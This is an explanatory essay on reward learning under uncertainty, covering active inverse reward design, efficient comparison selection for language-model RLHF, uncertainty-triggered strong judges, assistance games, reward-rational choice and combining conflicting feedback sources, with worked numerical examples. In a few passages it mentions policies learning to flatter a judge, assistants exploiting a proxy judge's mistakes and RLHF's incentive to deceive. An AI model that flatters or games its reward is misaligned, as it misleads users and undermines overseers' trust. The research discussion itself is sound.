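A cautious robot avoids both unfamiliar lava and an unfamiliar pot of gold. If it can ask the designer, it can avoid the lava and collect the gold. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list asking for help alongside risk-averse planning, and they expected the posterior over reward functions to be most useful for choosing follow-up questions. Language model researchers have since reported that well-chosen questions can reduce the number of comparisons a reward model needs about tenfold, though so far only with simulated judges.

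### Choosing between proxies

Sören Mindermann, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Hadfield-Menell, all at Berkeley, developed this use of the posterior in *Active Inverse Reward Design*. In the original method, the designer picks one proxy from a huge set, so her choice reveals only which behaviour she thinks is best in the training environment. Mindermann and colleagues instead give her a series of small sets, called queries, and ask which proxy in each set leads to the best behaviour. If none of them leads to her favourite behaviour, she has to compare behaviours she likes less, and her choice can reveal preferences that her favourite doesn't.

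The program picks the query $Q$ with the highest expected information gain about the true reward $r^*$:

$$I(Q)=\mathbb{H}[a\mid Q]-\mathbb{E}_{r^*}\,\mathbb{H}[a\mid Q,r^*]$$

Here $a$ is the designer's answer and $\mathbb{H}$ is entropy. The first term is the program's uncertainty about her answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the program knew her true reward, because she sometimes makes mistakes. Subtracting the second term rules out questions she would answer almost at random.

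### A query worked by hand

The running example in *Active Inverse Reward Design* is a program that buys flights for Alice. A simplified version has three flights and two candidate true rewards. Both candidates subtract 1 point per dollar and 5 points per stop, and one also subtracts 3 points for flying overnight.

| Flight | Alice doesn't mind overnight flights | Alice dislikes overnight flights |
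|---|---|---|
| $6, one stop, overnight | −11 | −14 |
| $7, direct, overnight | −7 | −10 |
| $8, one stop, daytime | −13 | −13 |

The $7 flight is best under both candidates, so a proxy that makes the program buy it gives almost no evidence about whether Alice dislikes overnight flights. With $\beta=1$, even prior odds, and equally many possible proxies leading to each flight, the probability that she dislikes them falls from 50% to 49%.

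Now the program offers her two proxies that ignore stops. The first counts only the price, so it selects the $6 flight. The second also subtracts 3 points for flying overnight, so it selects the $8 flight. Alice wants neither, but she has to choose. According to the designer model, she picks the second proxy 12% of the time if she doesn't mind overnight flights and 73% of the time if she dislikes them. If she picks the second, the probability that she dislikes them rises to 86%. If she picks the first, it falls to 23%. The expected information gain is 0.30 bits, out of the one bit needed to determine whether she dislikes overnight flights.

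Asking Alice to choose between the $6 flight and the $7 flight would not help determine which candidate reward is correct. Both flights are overnight, so she picks the direct one 98% of the time under either candidate.

Suppose the program then has to choose between a $6 overnight direct flight and an $8 daytime one. At even odds, the average penalty for flying overnight is 1.5 points, less than the $2 saving, so a planner that maximizes expected reward buys the overnight flight. At 86%, the average penalty is 2.6 points, so it buys the daytime flight. Alice's answer changes the average reward, so the program benefits from asking even if it isn't cautious. This differs from the lava example, where the posterior made no difference to a planner that maximizes expected reward.

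Small queries also make the inference require less computation. The denominator that made inverse reward design so hard to compute now covers only the few proxies in the query. Mindermann and colleagues worked out the behaviour for a pool of 100 proxies in advance, so they needed no planning while the designer answered.

### Tests with a simulated designer

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on a choice among 100 flights with 20 features each, and on a 10-by-10 gridworld in which a robot should approach hot objects and avoid cold ones. A simulated designer answered 20 queries. In one experiment, as few as five small, randomly chosen queries led to lower regret in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. Larger queries did better at first because they identify the best behaviour sooner, but small ones eventually led to lower regret.

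Choosing queries for information gain did better still. Building each query one proxy at a time worked as well as searching over 10,000 random queries. Mindermann and colleagues also asked the designer to set a single weight while the program fixed the others at informative values, and this worked well. They show most of these results as curves, without exact figures.

The simulated designer's errors matched the inference model exactly in kind and frequency, but real designers' errors may not. In another experiment, the program wrongly modeled the reward as linear, when it actually depended on products of features. The program ended up with little uncertainty about the reward but still made bad choices in new environments.

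The method also doesn't help with lava if the training map has none, because no proxy in a query can then lead the robot into it. The program needs new environments to ask about, and He and Dragan's system proposes them. Liampas instead collects the environments that the robot encounters in use and asks the same query about each one in a batch. The designer answers separately for each environment because the better of two proxies may differ from map to map.

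### From proxies to pairs of answers

For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, choosing between two proxies amounts to choosing between the answers that score highest under each. Developers already collect such choices for RLHF. Active inverse reward design could add a way to decide which answers people should compare.

Researchers were already asking for feedback where the reward was uncertain before 2017. Mindermann and colleagues take their information-gain formula from a 2011 paper by Neil Houlsby and colleagues, and also cite 2012 work on choosing comparisons for robots. In 2017, the same year as inverse reward design, Paul Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of behaviours on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed. They called this rule a crude approximation, and their tests suggested that it made performance worse in some tasks. Gleave and Irving later tried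 to choose comparisons for a language reward model. Their method did no better than random selection, but the work connects Gleave, one of the Berkeley authors, with language model training.

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) had more success in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*. They froze Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, and trained ten small heads on its embeddings, penalizing each head for moving away from its random starting weights. For each prompt, Gemini Nano wrote 100 answers and a selection rule picked two to compare. They used a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro in place of human judges.

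The usual practice is to compare two random answers. A rule called infomax chooses the pair on which the heads' predicted preferences vary most. Another rule, double Thompson sampling, picks a head at random and takes its favourite answer, then draws heads again until one has a different favourite. The difference matters in a case like this, with two heads and four answers:

| Answer | First head | Second head |
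|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 4 |
| Q | 4 | 5 |
| R | 1 | −2 |
| S | −2 | 1 |

The heads' predictions differ most for R and S. The first head gives R a 95% chance of beating S, and the second gives it 5%. For P against Q, the figures are 73% and 27%. Infomax therefore selects R and S for feedback, although both heads score them below P and Q. Double Thompson sampling selects P and Q, because neither head scores R or S highest.

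Dwaracherla and colleagues had the reward model pick one of 100 new answers, then measured how often the simulated judge preferred that pick to an ordinary answer from Gemini Nano. Double Thompson sampling reached the same win rate as random pairs with about a tenth of the 30,000 comparisons. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind, possibly because it kept gathering information that didn't help find the best answer. The best rule without an uncertainty estimate favoured high-scoring answers, and it also needed many more comparisons than double Thompson sampling.

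They also tested whether the heads' disagreement reflected epistemic uncertainty. The ensemble and a single reward model predicted individual choices about equally well, but the ensemble was much better at predicting several choices jointly. Joint predictions can separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. If one head gives an answer a 90% chance of winning and another gives it 10%, the average is 50%, but under either head two judges would have an 82% chance of agreeing. Under a single model that predicts 50%, they would have only a 50% chance of agreeing.

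### Asking while the policy trains

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) also trained the language model, which the 2024 experiment had left unchanged. They used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model as the policy and a simulated judge based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. After every 64 comparisons, they updated the reward model, 100 uncertainty heads and the policy. For each new prompt, the current policy wrote 16 answers, and infomax selected two for the judge.

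One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." A rule based on the margin between two scores might well have picked the less informative pair.

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, Asghari and colleagues' method matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000 comparisons of the original model's answers. They put the gains from earlier work on choosing comparisons for language models at two to five times. Part of their own gain came from comparing the current policy's answers instead. A version that did this but picked its pairs at random also did much better than ordinary RLHF, and they show the further gain from using uncertainty only in a plot.

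Asghari and colleagues project that a million comparisons would do the work of a billion, a thousandfold gain. They get this by fitting the curve

$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

to the share of wins $w$ after $n$ comparisons, with separate constants $a$ and $b$ for each method. For the gain to grow from 10 at 20,000 comparisons to 1,000 at a million, the new method's $b$ has to be about 2.2 times that of ordinary RLHF, and both curves have to keep their shape far beyond the 200,000 prompts available for training. The tenfold gain is a measurement, and the thousandfold one is a guess about the curves.

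This method uses uncertainty only to choose which answers the judge compares. The policy still trains on a single estimate of the reward, so the uncertainty does not make it cautious. The KL penalty also protects less than usual, because it keeps the policy close to a moving average of its own recent versions, and that average can move away from the reference policy. The main protection is that the judge sees new kinds of answers soon after the policy starts producing them. But if the judge likes flattery, the policy will presumably also learn to flatter from fewer comparisons. The experiment couldn't detect this, because the same simulator supplied the labels and measured the results.

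### Why it worked this time

Neither paper cites Gleave and Irving's negative result, although Asghari and colleagues thank Irving for conversations. It is therefore unclear why the outcomes differ, but comparing the experiments suggests some possible reasons.

Noisy labels are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Gleave and Irving suspected that variation between annotators had hidden the uncertainty they were looking for. But the simulated judge in Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiment was also noisy. It gave the same answer to a repeated question only about 62% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

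The range of comparisons to choose from may matter more. Gleave and Irving's program chose one of 16 existing comparisons at each step. With 100 answers to a prompt, Dwaracherla and colleagues' rules could choose from 4,950 pairs, including pairs of unusually good answers. Dwaracherla and colleagues also used a penalty to keep their heads different from one another, which Gleave and Irving did not. A neural network's feedback may also be easier to learn from than real people's, especially when the network belongs to the same family as the model being trained. Nobody has separated these explanations, and a test with human judges would be the most useful next step.

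The connection to Berkeley is weak here. Dwaracherla and colleagues build on research into bandit problems, in which a program learns which options pay best by trying them. Their examples of seeking information include a paper on self-driving cars that Dragan co-wrote, but they don't cite inverse reward design.

### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

Reinforcement learning produces far more pairs of answers than people could compare, so a developer might ask a stronger language model about the uncertain ones. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, did this with DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model that is accurate but slow. Their own reward model had 8 billion parameters and trained on 6,766 comparisons. It estimates the difference between two answers directly, which avoids the arbitrary zero points that can make an ensemble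 appear to disagree. Its uncertainty about a pair is

$$u=\sqrt{1+\lambda\,\phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi}$$

where $\phi$ represents the pair and $\Sigma$ is small in the directions that the training comparisons covered, much as in the Bayesian last layer. If $u$ exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 decides which answer is better or declares a tie. The formula aims to measure only epistemic uncertainty, since a stronger judge can't settle a question on which people are simply divided.

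Xu and colleagues compared this with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore attractive style and recognize better content, the accuracies were:

| Share sent to the judge | Chosen by uncertainty | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
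| All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, so counting calls slightly overstates the savings, but the method still saved time. On RewardBench, sending the judge 9.2% of pairs, chosen by uncertainty, gave 89.2% accuracy in 245 seconds, while sending it 42.5%, chosen at random, gave 89.1% in 541 seconds.

The benefit to a trained policy was smaller. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, the policy won 28.1% of the time without the judge, 29.8% when the judge received the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs, and 28.5% when it received a similar share chosen at random. On another benchmark, MT-Bench, the best random version did as well as the best uncertainty-based one.

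Asking a judge to compare answers can correct a reward in ways that a penalty can't. Suppose the reward model wrongly scores a padded answer 4 points above each of three others. The padded answer's advantage, the average of the three differences, is then +4. Pan and colleagues' method would move that advantage towards zero. But if the judge prefers the other answer in all three pairs, and each verdict counts as 95% certain, the advantage becomes −2.9. The judge could also confirm that an unusual answer is good.

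But the judge sees only the pairs the reward model is uncertain about. If every hurried annotator preferred copied summaries, the reward model would be confident about them and the judge could not correct it. Xu and colleagues also did not retrain the reward model on the judge's verdicts, so it would be just as uncertain about similar pairs next time. They suggest doing so as an extension, along with sending the most uncertain pairs to people.

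*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes that an AI judge weaker than the system it oversees should ask for further guidance when it is unsure. However, the paper warns that language models are unreliable at reporting their own uncertainty, and that many established ways of estimating it are hard to apply at their scale.

### Staying uncertain while helping

These questions all concern what a reward model should learn in training, but a deployed assistant also has to deal with uncertainty about what its current user wants. Berkeley researchers study this as an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant share a reward but only the person knows what it is. The assistant has to learn the reward from what the person does while it is helping. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others described these games in 2016, and Alan Fern and colleagues had published a similar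 formulation in 2014.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea in a simplified version of the building game Minecraft. A person sees the plan of a house, but the assistant doesn't. Correctly placing or removing a block earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1 point. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, whereas earlier studies used fewer than 20 goals.

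PPO failed at this because most of the assistant's guesses early in training were wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing. The best of four versions built only 7% of the house. The new algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from choosing what to do. One part of its network gives probabilities for the block that belongs in each position, and another predicts the person's next action. A search procedure then uses both to plan ahead. If there is an 80% chance that a position needs a stone block, placing one gains 0.6 points on average. At 50% the average gain is zero, and the assistant can do something more useful until the person reveals more of the plan.

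With a simulated person, the AssistanceZero assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate expert helpers, as in the supervised fine-tuning stage of RLHF, built 3% and saved the person about four actions. Real participants rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. Participants were impressed by how the AssistanceZero assistant learned from corrections. In one case it had built the walls too tall, and after the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

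Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, which is hard to apply here because people can't easily judge single moves. The assistant trained by imitation also had few examples to learn from, since the expert had helped in only nine recorded games. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) says AssistanceZero performs well in practice but describes provably optimal learning in assistance games as an open problem.

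The Minecraft assistant can only move, place blocks and break them, so it can't ask questions and learns by watching instead. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that a language model trained in an assistance game would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, and that RLHF discourages them because it usually rewards one reply at a time. Suppose a request has two readings, and the likelier one is right 60% of the time. If a correct answer is worth 10 points and a wrong one nothing, guessing is worth 6 on average. Asking first leads to the right answer, so it is worth 9 after subtracting a point for the user's effort. A rater who sees only the next reply would compare an answer that might be right with no answer, and may well prefer the guess.

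Laidlaw and colleagues propose treating a whole conversation as the game. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would try to help, and another model would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. They expect this to reward asking questions and reduce the incentive to deceive, because the judge would be given the task and would not have to rely on the user's impression. They have not tried it on a language model. The judge's verdict would also be a proxy reward, so an assistant that was suitably uncertain about the user's task could still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

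## One model of many feedback types

When a participant in the Minecraft study broke a block, the assistant treated this as evidence about the house she wanted. People also reveal what they want when they demonstrate a task, push a robot aside, switch it off, or pick one of two answers. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposed one statistical model for all these kinds of feedback. Milli and Dragan had both worked on inverse reward design, which is a special case of the model. Researchers have since examined the model in gridworlds and simulated robots, but few, if any, seem to have applied it directly to language models.

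### Feedback as a choice

Jeon and colleagues treat every act of feedback as a choice from a set of options $\mathcal C$. The options may be buttons, pushes or sentences, none of which has a reward of its own, so a grounding function $\psi$ maps each option to the behaviour it stands for. A person with reward $r$ then chooses option $c^*$ with probability

$$P(c^*\mid r,\mathcal C)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\psi(c^*)}[r(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{c\in\mathcal C}\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\big)}$$

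where $\xi$ is a stretch of behaviour, such as a route. Better options are exponentially more likely, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses well, as it did for designers in inverse reward design. Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form by assuming that people settle for options that fall short of the best by some average amount. Of all the distributions with that average shortfall, this one has the highest entropy, so it adds the fewest further assumptions.

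To apply the formula to a new kind of feedback, a researcher has to specify the options and the grounding:

| Feedback | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours on show | That behaviour |
| Demonstration | Every behaviour the person could have shown | That behaviour |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's route, bent smoothly to fit the push |
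| Switching off | Switching off, or doing nothing | Standing still from now on, or finishing the planned route |
| Proxy reward | Every reward the designer could have written | What the robot does in training when it plans with that reward |

For a comparison, the denominator has two terms and the formula reduces to $\sigma(\beta[r(\xi_1)-r(\xi_2)])$. With $\beta=1$, this is the Bradley–Terry model used in RLHF. Switching off has the same form, with the stopped route as $\xi_1$ and the planned one as $\xi_2$, so pressing the button is evidence that the rest of the plan was worse than standing still. For a demonstration, the denominator sums over every possible route, so one demonstration can rule out more rewards than one comparison. For a correction, it sums over the routes that other pushes would have produced. For a proxy reward, it sums over the results of other proxies, as in inverse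 reward design.

The model also covers feedback that people give without meaning to. If a carpet in a busy house shows no footprints, the residents have probably been walking around it, and a robot can infer that it should too. People tend to judge behaviour against what they expected, so Jeon and colleagues treat praise as a choice of what the robot did and criticism as a choice of what the person had expected instead. On this reading, a user who gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs-down is comparing it with an expected answer that isn't recorded.

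### A comparison and a correction together

If the pieces of feedback are independent given the true reward, the robot can multiply their probabilities, as Ratner and colleagues did for separate proxy rewards. Suppose a robot is crossing a room with a rug. It loses 1 point for each step and either 3 points or nothing for each rug cell, depending on whether its owner minds. The two possibilities start out equally likely, and $\beta$ is 1.

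The owner first compares a four-step route over one rug cell with a six-step route around the rug, and picks the longer one. If she minds the rug, the routes score −7 and −6, so she would make this choice 73% of the time. If she doesn't mind, they score −4 and −6, and she would make it 12% of the time. Her choice therefore raises the odds that she minds from 1:1 to about 6:1.

Later the robot starts on a five-step route that crosses two rug cells. She can leave it alone, nudge it onto a six-step route that crosses one, or push it onto an eight-step route that avoids the rug.

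| Option | Score if she minds | Probability | Score if she doesn't | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | −11 | 3.5% | −5 | 70.5% |
| Nudge | −9 | 25.9% | −6 | 25.9% |
| Push clear of the rug | −8 | 70.5% | −8 | 3.5% |

She pushes the robot clear of the rug, which is 20 times as likely if she minds. Together the two pieces of feedback raise the odds that she minds to about 123:1, a probability of 99.2%. A nudge would also have moved the robot away from the rug, but it would have left the odds at 6:1. What the robot learns from a correction depends on the other corrections she could have made.

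### Experiments with mixed feedback

Jeon and colleagues worked through one combination of feedback types on a simulated robot arm that had to trade off efficiency against its distance from a person and a table. They started with 1,371 candidate weightings of these goals and a proxy reward that worked in two training environments. Many candidates fitted the proxy equally well but produced bad motions in two new environments. The researchers then improved one of the robot's motions by hand and answered one comparison. After that, every remaining candidate produced motions as good as the true reward's in all four environments. This is a single example, and the researchers chose the feedback themselves and treated each choice as perfectly rational.

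A robot that can learn from several kinds of feedback has to choose which kind to request. Jeon and colleagues suggest the one with the highest expected information gain, the measure active inverse reward design uses to choose queries, minus a penalty for any human time required. They tested a simpler version in gridworlds with simulated people and 50 different true rewards. At each of ten steps, the program requested either a demonstration or a comparison, whichever would rule out more of the rewards still compatible with the feedback.

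Demonstrations shrank the set quickly and then stopped helping, while comparisons worked more slowly but eventually shrank it further. Using both led to lower regret than demonstrations alone and needed fewer requests than comparisons alone. The best order was demonstrations first, then comparisons.

RLHF follows the same order, with supervised fine-tuning on example answers and then comparisons. This is not a sign of Berkeley influence, because Jeon and colleagues present their result as support for earlier work, including a 2018 paper in which Borja Ibarz and colleagues set that order by hand for Atari games. The two stages of RLHF also don't share a posterior. The example answers train the policy, and they affect the later stage only through the reference policy and the answers it produces for people to compare.

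The assumption of independence fails when people can choose which kind of feedback to give. If someone switches a robot off when she could have corrected it, no correction was good enough. In another gridworld, every available correction led through lava. A robot that took the unused corrections into account became more certain that lava was bad than one that considered only the shutdown, and it had lower regret in new environments. The extra inference backfired when the simulated person had picked the kind of feedback at random, because the robot treated an arbitrary choice as informative.

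### When two sources conflict

Multiplying probabilities works badly when one of the sources is wrong. Suppose the true reward has a weight for flattery. Expert testers' judgements put the weight at 0 and users' clicks put it at 1, each as a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. The product of two normal distributions with means $m_1,m_2$ and standard deviations $s_1,s_2$ is another normal distribution, with

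$$m=\frac{m_1/s_1^2+m_2/s_2^2}{1/s_1^2+1/s_2^2},\qquad s=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1/s_1^2+1/s_2^2}}$$

The combined belief has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.07. It is narrower than either source's distribution, yet its mean is five of the sources' standard deviations from each source's mean. The formula for $s$ does not contain the distance between the two means, so the belief would be equally narrow if the sources had agreed. A planner that relies on this belief to decide when to be cautious would therefore not respond to the conflict.

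In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) consider what a robot should infer when two sources of information about a person's preferences conflict. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov did the work at Berkeley. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. A program that learns from her words is confident that she prefers toast, while one that learns from her behaviour is confident that she prefers cake. She may have mentioned toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat better but keep giving in to temptation. At least one program has a wrong model of Alice, but it is unclear which. Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that the robot should therefore become less certain about what she prefers.

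They set out four properties that the combined distribution over rewards should have:

- It includes every reward that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other, in case each source is wrong about different features.
- It includes intermediate trade-offs between features.
- Where both sources lead to the same behaviour, the rewards in the distribution lead to it too. Otherwise the robot would be too uncertain to do anything useful.
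- It gives the behaviour favoured by each source about the same probability, even if one source uses much larger numbers.

A choice between flights shows why intermediate trade-offs matter. Four flights cost $1, $2, $6 and $9 and take nine, five, two and one hours respectively. One source weights time nine times as heavily as money, which favours the $9 flight. The other does the reverse, which favours the $1 flight. If Alice values an hour at $2, the $6 flight is best, and if she values it at $1, the $2 flight is best. An assistant that considered only the two original rewards would never ask her about either of these middle flights.

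### Mixing behaviour instead of rewards

Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) mixes the behaviour that the two rewards produce. To sample a reward, the program picks a share $b$ at random and simulates a set of routes, planning a share $b$ of them with the first reward and the rest with the second. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward that would lead to this mixture. Repeating this with new values of $b$ gives a distribution over rewards. In the experiments, $b$ came from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1, so most samples resembled one of the two original rewards.

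Every reward in the distribution leads to average behaviour between that of the two sources. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that, as a result, none of these rewards can do worse, by the true reward, than the worse of the two sources. When the sources agree on some aspect of behaviour, every reward sampled from the distribution agrees with them. This keeps the robot useful, but it also preserves any mistake that both sources share, as when all the hurried annotators favoured copied summaries.

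MIRD lacks the first two properties in the list, at least when the sources disagree about several features. A variant called MIRD-IF (for "independent features") restores them by simulating behaviour from every combination of the two sources' weights, but it no longer guarantees that the distribution keeps whatever part of the behaviour the sources agree on.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared these methods with five simpler ones in a small gridworld kitchen. The robot can turn flour into dough and then dough into cake or toast, or it can turn flour directly into pasta. None of these steps is reversible. Before each action $a$ in state $s$, the planner subtracts a penalty for the options it would lose:

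$$Q(s,a)-\lambda\,\mathbb E_r\big[\max\big(Q_r(s,\varnothing)-Q_r(s,a),\,0\big)\big]$$

$Q$ is the total reward the robot can still expect after an action, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and the average runs over the distribution of rewards. This caution differs from planning for the worst case. The robot can start on a plan and stop just before a step that would rule out something its owner might want.

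In one test, the first source valued cake at 3, the second valued toast at 3, and both valued pasta at 1. With MIRD, the robot made dough, which keeps cake and toast possible but rules out pasta. With MIRD-IF, it kept the flour, because Alice's true reward might combine the first source's 0 for toast with the second source's 0 for cake, which would make pasta the best option. Either decision is reasonable, depending on how much one trusts the sources. Adding the two rewards, a common way to combine signals in language model training, left no uncertainty, and the robot made cake or toast.

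In another test, both sources gave cake a positive weight, one about 0.1 and the other about 1. The only method that failed was multiplying two normal distributions. Each had a standard deviation of 1, so the combined weight had a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71. That left a 22% chance that Alice dislikes cake, although both sources indicated that she likes it, and the robot didn't make a cake. This method is too certain when the distributions are narrow and the sources disagree, and too uncertain when the distributions are wide and the sources agree.

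When one source valued toast at 1 and the other valued cake between 0.01 and 0.7, the two versions of MIRD were the least likely to favor toast just because its value was larger, but they sometimes left the robot doing nothing.

These results come from one toy environment with five random seeds, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues didn't test whether the distributions lead to better questions. The method also needs a full run of inverse reinforcement learning for each sample, which they say could take a prohibitive amount of computation in realistic settings. With language models, a developer could easily train one policy on each reward and mix their answers in any proportion. Bou and colleagues have recovered rewards from small language models' answers, so inverse reinforcement learning is at least possible with such models, but combining it with mixed answers is only a suggestion.

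### Options the person never had

Sources of feedback can conflict because a robot is wrong about what people could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed the cheaper, larger packet next to it. A robot that assumes she considered both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

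The same mistake can reverse what a program learns from example answers. Suppose an annotator has ten minutes to write an answer, enough to produce a draft with one error or a draft with two. She submits the draft with one error. The program treats two possible rewards as equally likely, −1 per error and +1 per error, and uses $\beta=1$.

| Options the program assumes | Probability that she dislikes errors |
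|---|---|
| One error or two (correct) | 73% |
| None or one | 27% |
| None, one or two | 50% |

If the program assumes she could have written a flawless answer and overlooks the draft with two errors, her choice looks like the worst available, so the program concludes that she likes errors. Adding the overlooked draft to the assumed options prevents this mistake, but the program then learns nothing from her choice.

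Freedman and colleagues found the same pattern in gridworlds with lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route from one set, and the robot assumed she had chosen from another. They measured regret against a robot that knew the right set. The median regret was zero in every type of mismatch, because the robot's plan usually didn't change, but the averages differed greatly. When the best route was missing from the person's set but the robot's set contained all of hers and more, the average regret was 0.23. When the robot's set also left out some of her options, the average was 2.06 and the worst case was 24.7.

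Some mismatches between the options a person has and the options the robot assumes she has do no harm on average. If she would choose the same route from either set, swapping the two sets turns a loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is therefore zero when both arrangements are equally likely. They tentatively advise assuming a large set of options, since this makes the worst kind of mistake rarer.

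Most of the choice sets were random, but one was based on a plausible human habit. The person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because "goal" sounds like the end of a task. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several. The best of the routes she considered was long and crossed lava. The robot assumed she had rejected a route that avoided lava, and its regret was 0.67.

This problem affects comparisons between chatbot answers less than most feedback, because the developer knows which two answers the annotator was shown. But an annotator who reads only the opening paragraphs is in much the same position as the shopper. The problem affects written answers, edits and clicks more, because the developer has to guess the alternatives. Jeon and colleagues had already warned that when nobody observes the set of options, the assumed set may be wrong.

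### Six kinds of feedback on simulated robots

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, tested a wider range of feedback. They trained neural reward models on six types:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons
- demonstrations
- corrections
- descriptions, which assign a reward to a group of similar situations and actions
- comparisons between two such descriptions

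Six of the ten tasks involved controlling simulated bodies that walk or swim, one involved a robot arm, and three involved driving. None involved language, and Metz and colleagues name language model alignment as a direction for future work. They generated all the feedback from the tasks' true rewards and expert policies, with about 10,000 items of each type per dataset.

The two descriptive types generally produced the best policies, though demonstrations did best on the swimming task. Across the tasks, other types matched or beat comparisons, the type that RLHF relies on. Descriptions were also less affected by added noise than most types. But they had an advantage that people could hardly reproduce, because each of the 10,000 descriptions gave the average true reward of a small group of situations as a number. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of feedback is difficult to collect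 in practice.

A reward model's correlation with the true reward did not reliably predict how well the resulting policy performed. On the humanoid walking task, policies came close to expert performance although the learned rewards correlated only weakly with the true one. On the four-legged "ant" task, the correlations were high but the policies fell short. These results raise a concern about methods that set a penalty from such a correlation, although Laidlaw and colleagues measure the correlation under the reference policy, while Metz and colleagues used a separate validation set.

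Metz and colleagues combined the six feedback types by averaging the predictions of the separate reward models trained on each. A second version gave each reward model more weight where the members of its small ensemble agreed. The combination matched the best single type on one running task, but on a walking task it did no better than the average of the single types, and sometimes worse. In preliminary runs on the running task, combinations did better without corrections, the weakest type there.

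The researchers used Jeon and colleagues' model to define several of the feedback types but not to combine them. Averaging predictions is simpler than computing one posterior, but weighting the average by confidence doesn't resolve conflicts between sources. Two equally confident reward models that put a weight at 0 and at 1 would again average to 0.5. The tests therefore show that many kinds of feedback can train a useful reward model, but they provide little evidence on whether a single inference over all of them works better than separate ones.

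### Language models

Jeon and colleagues listed instructions as one of their feedback types, and Lin and colleagues' flight-booking program later came closest to applying this model to language. Metz and colleagues point to work by Theodore Sumers, Hadfield-Menell and others on instructions and descriptions as feedback, but that work used a simple bandit task. Neither project fit a chatbot's reward to comparisons, edits, ratings and example answers through one likelihood.

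Some recent research extends the range of feedback for language models, particularly to signals that users give unintentionally. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) reports that such signals, especially mouse movements, greatly improve a reward model's predictions of which answer a person prefers. From the text alone, a prompted Claude model was right in only 53% of 695 comparisons, and a smaller model trained on the text was right in 56%.

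*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) identifies two difficulties with learning from implicit feedback such as clicks: the data contain no definite negative examples, and selection bias affects which examples they contain. If users are equally likely to be satisfied or dissatisfied, and 10% of satisfied users and 1% of dissatisfied ones click a thumbs-up, a click raises the probability that the user was satisfied to 91%. The absence of a click lowers it only to 48%, because most users don't click either way. A reward model that counted every missing click as a complaint would therefore be badly wrong. The paper's method, ImplicitRM, estimates the probability that each example belongs to a particular group of users' responses. The paper reports more accurate reward models and better RLHF results. In Jeon and colleagues' terms, doing nothing is also one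 of the options, and the developer has to model how often people choose it for reasons unrelated to the answer.

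## How language model training combines feedback signals

A chatbot's developers may have feedback from users' clicks, annotators' comparisons, unit tests, written criteria and error messages. Published training methods usually turn each signal into a number and combine the numbers, whereas reward-rational choice would compute one posterior from all the signals. The Berkeley account has three parts: a single hidden true reward, a likelihood that describes how each kind of feedback depends on it, and a belief that becomes less certain when sources conflict, which was the aim of Multitask Inverse Reward Design. Some training methods have something like one of these parts, but none in common use appears to have all three.

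### Weighted sums

The simplest method gives each reward $R_k$ a weight $w_k$ and adds them up:

$$R(x,y)=\sum_k w_k\,R_k(x,y)$$

Suppose an honest answer scores 2 for quality and 0 for user approval, and a flattering answer scores 1 for quality and 1.5 for approval. If quality has a weight of 1 and approval a weight of 0.5, the honest answer has the higher weighted total, 2 to 1.75. If the weight on approval rises to 1, the flattering answer has the higher total, 2.5 to 2.

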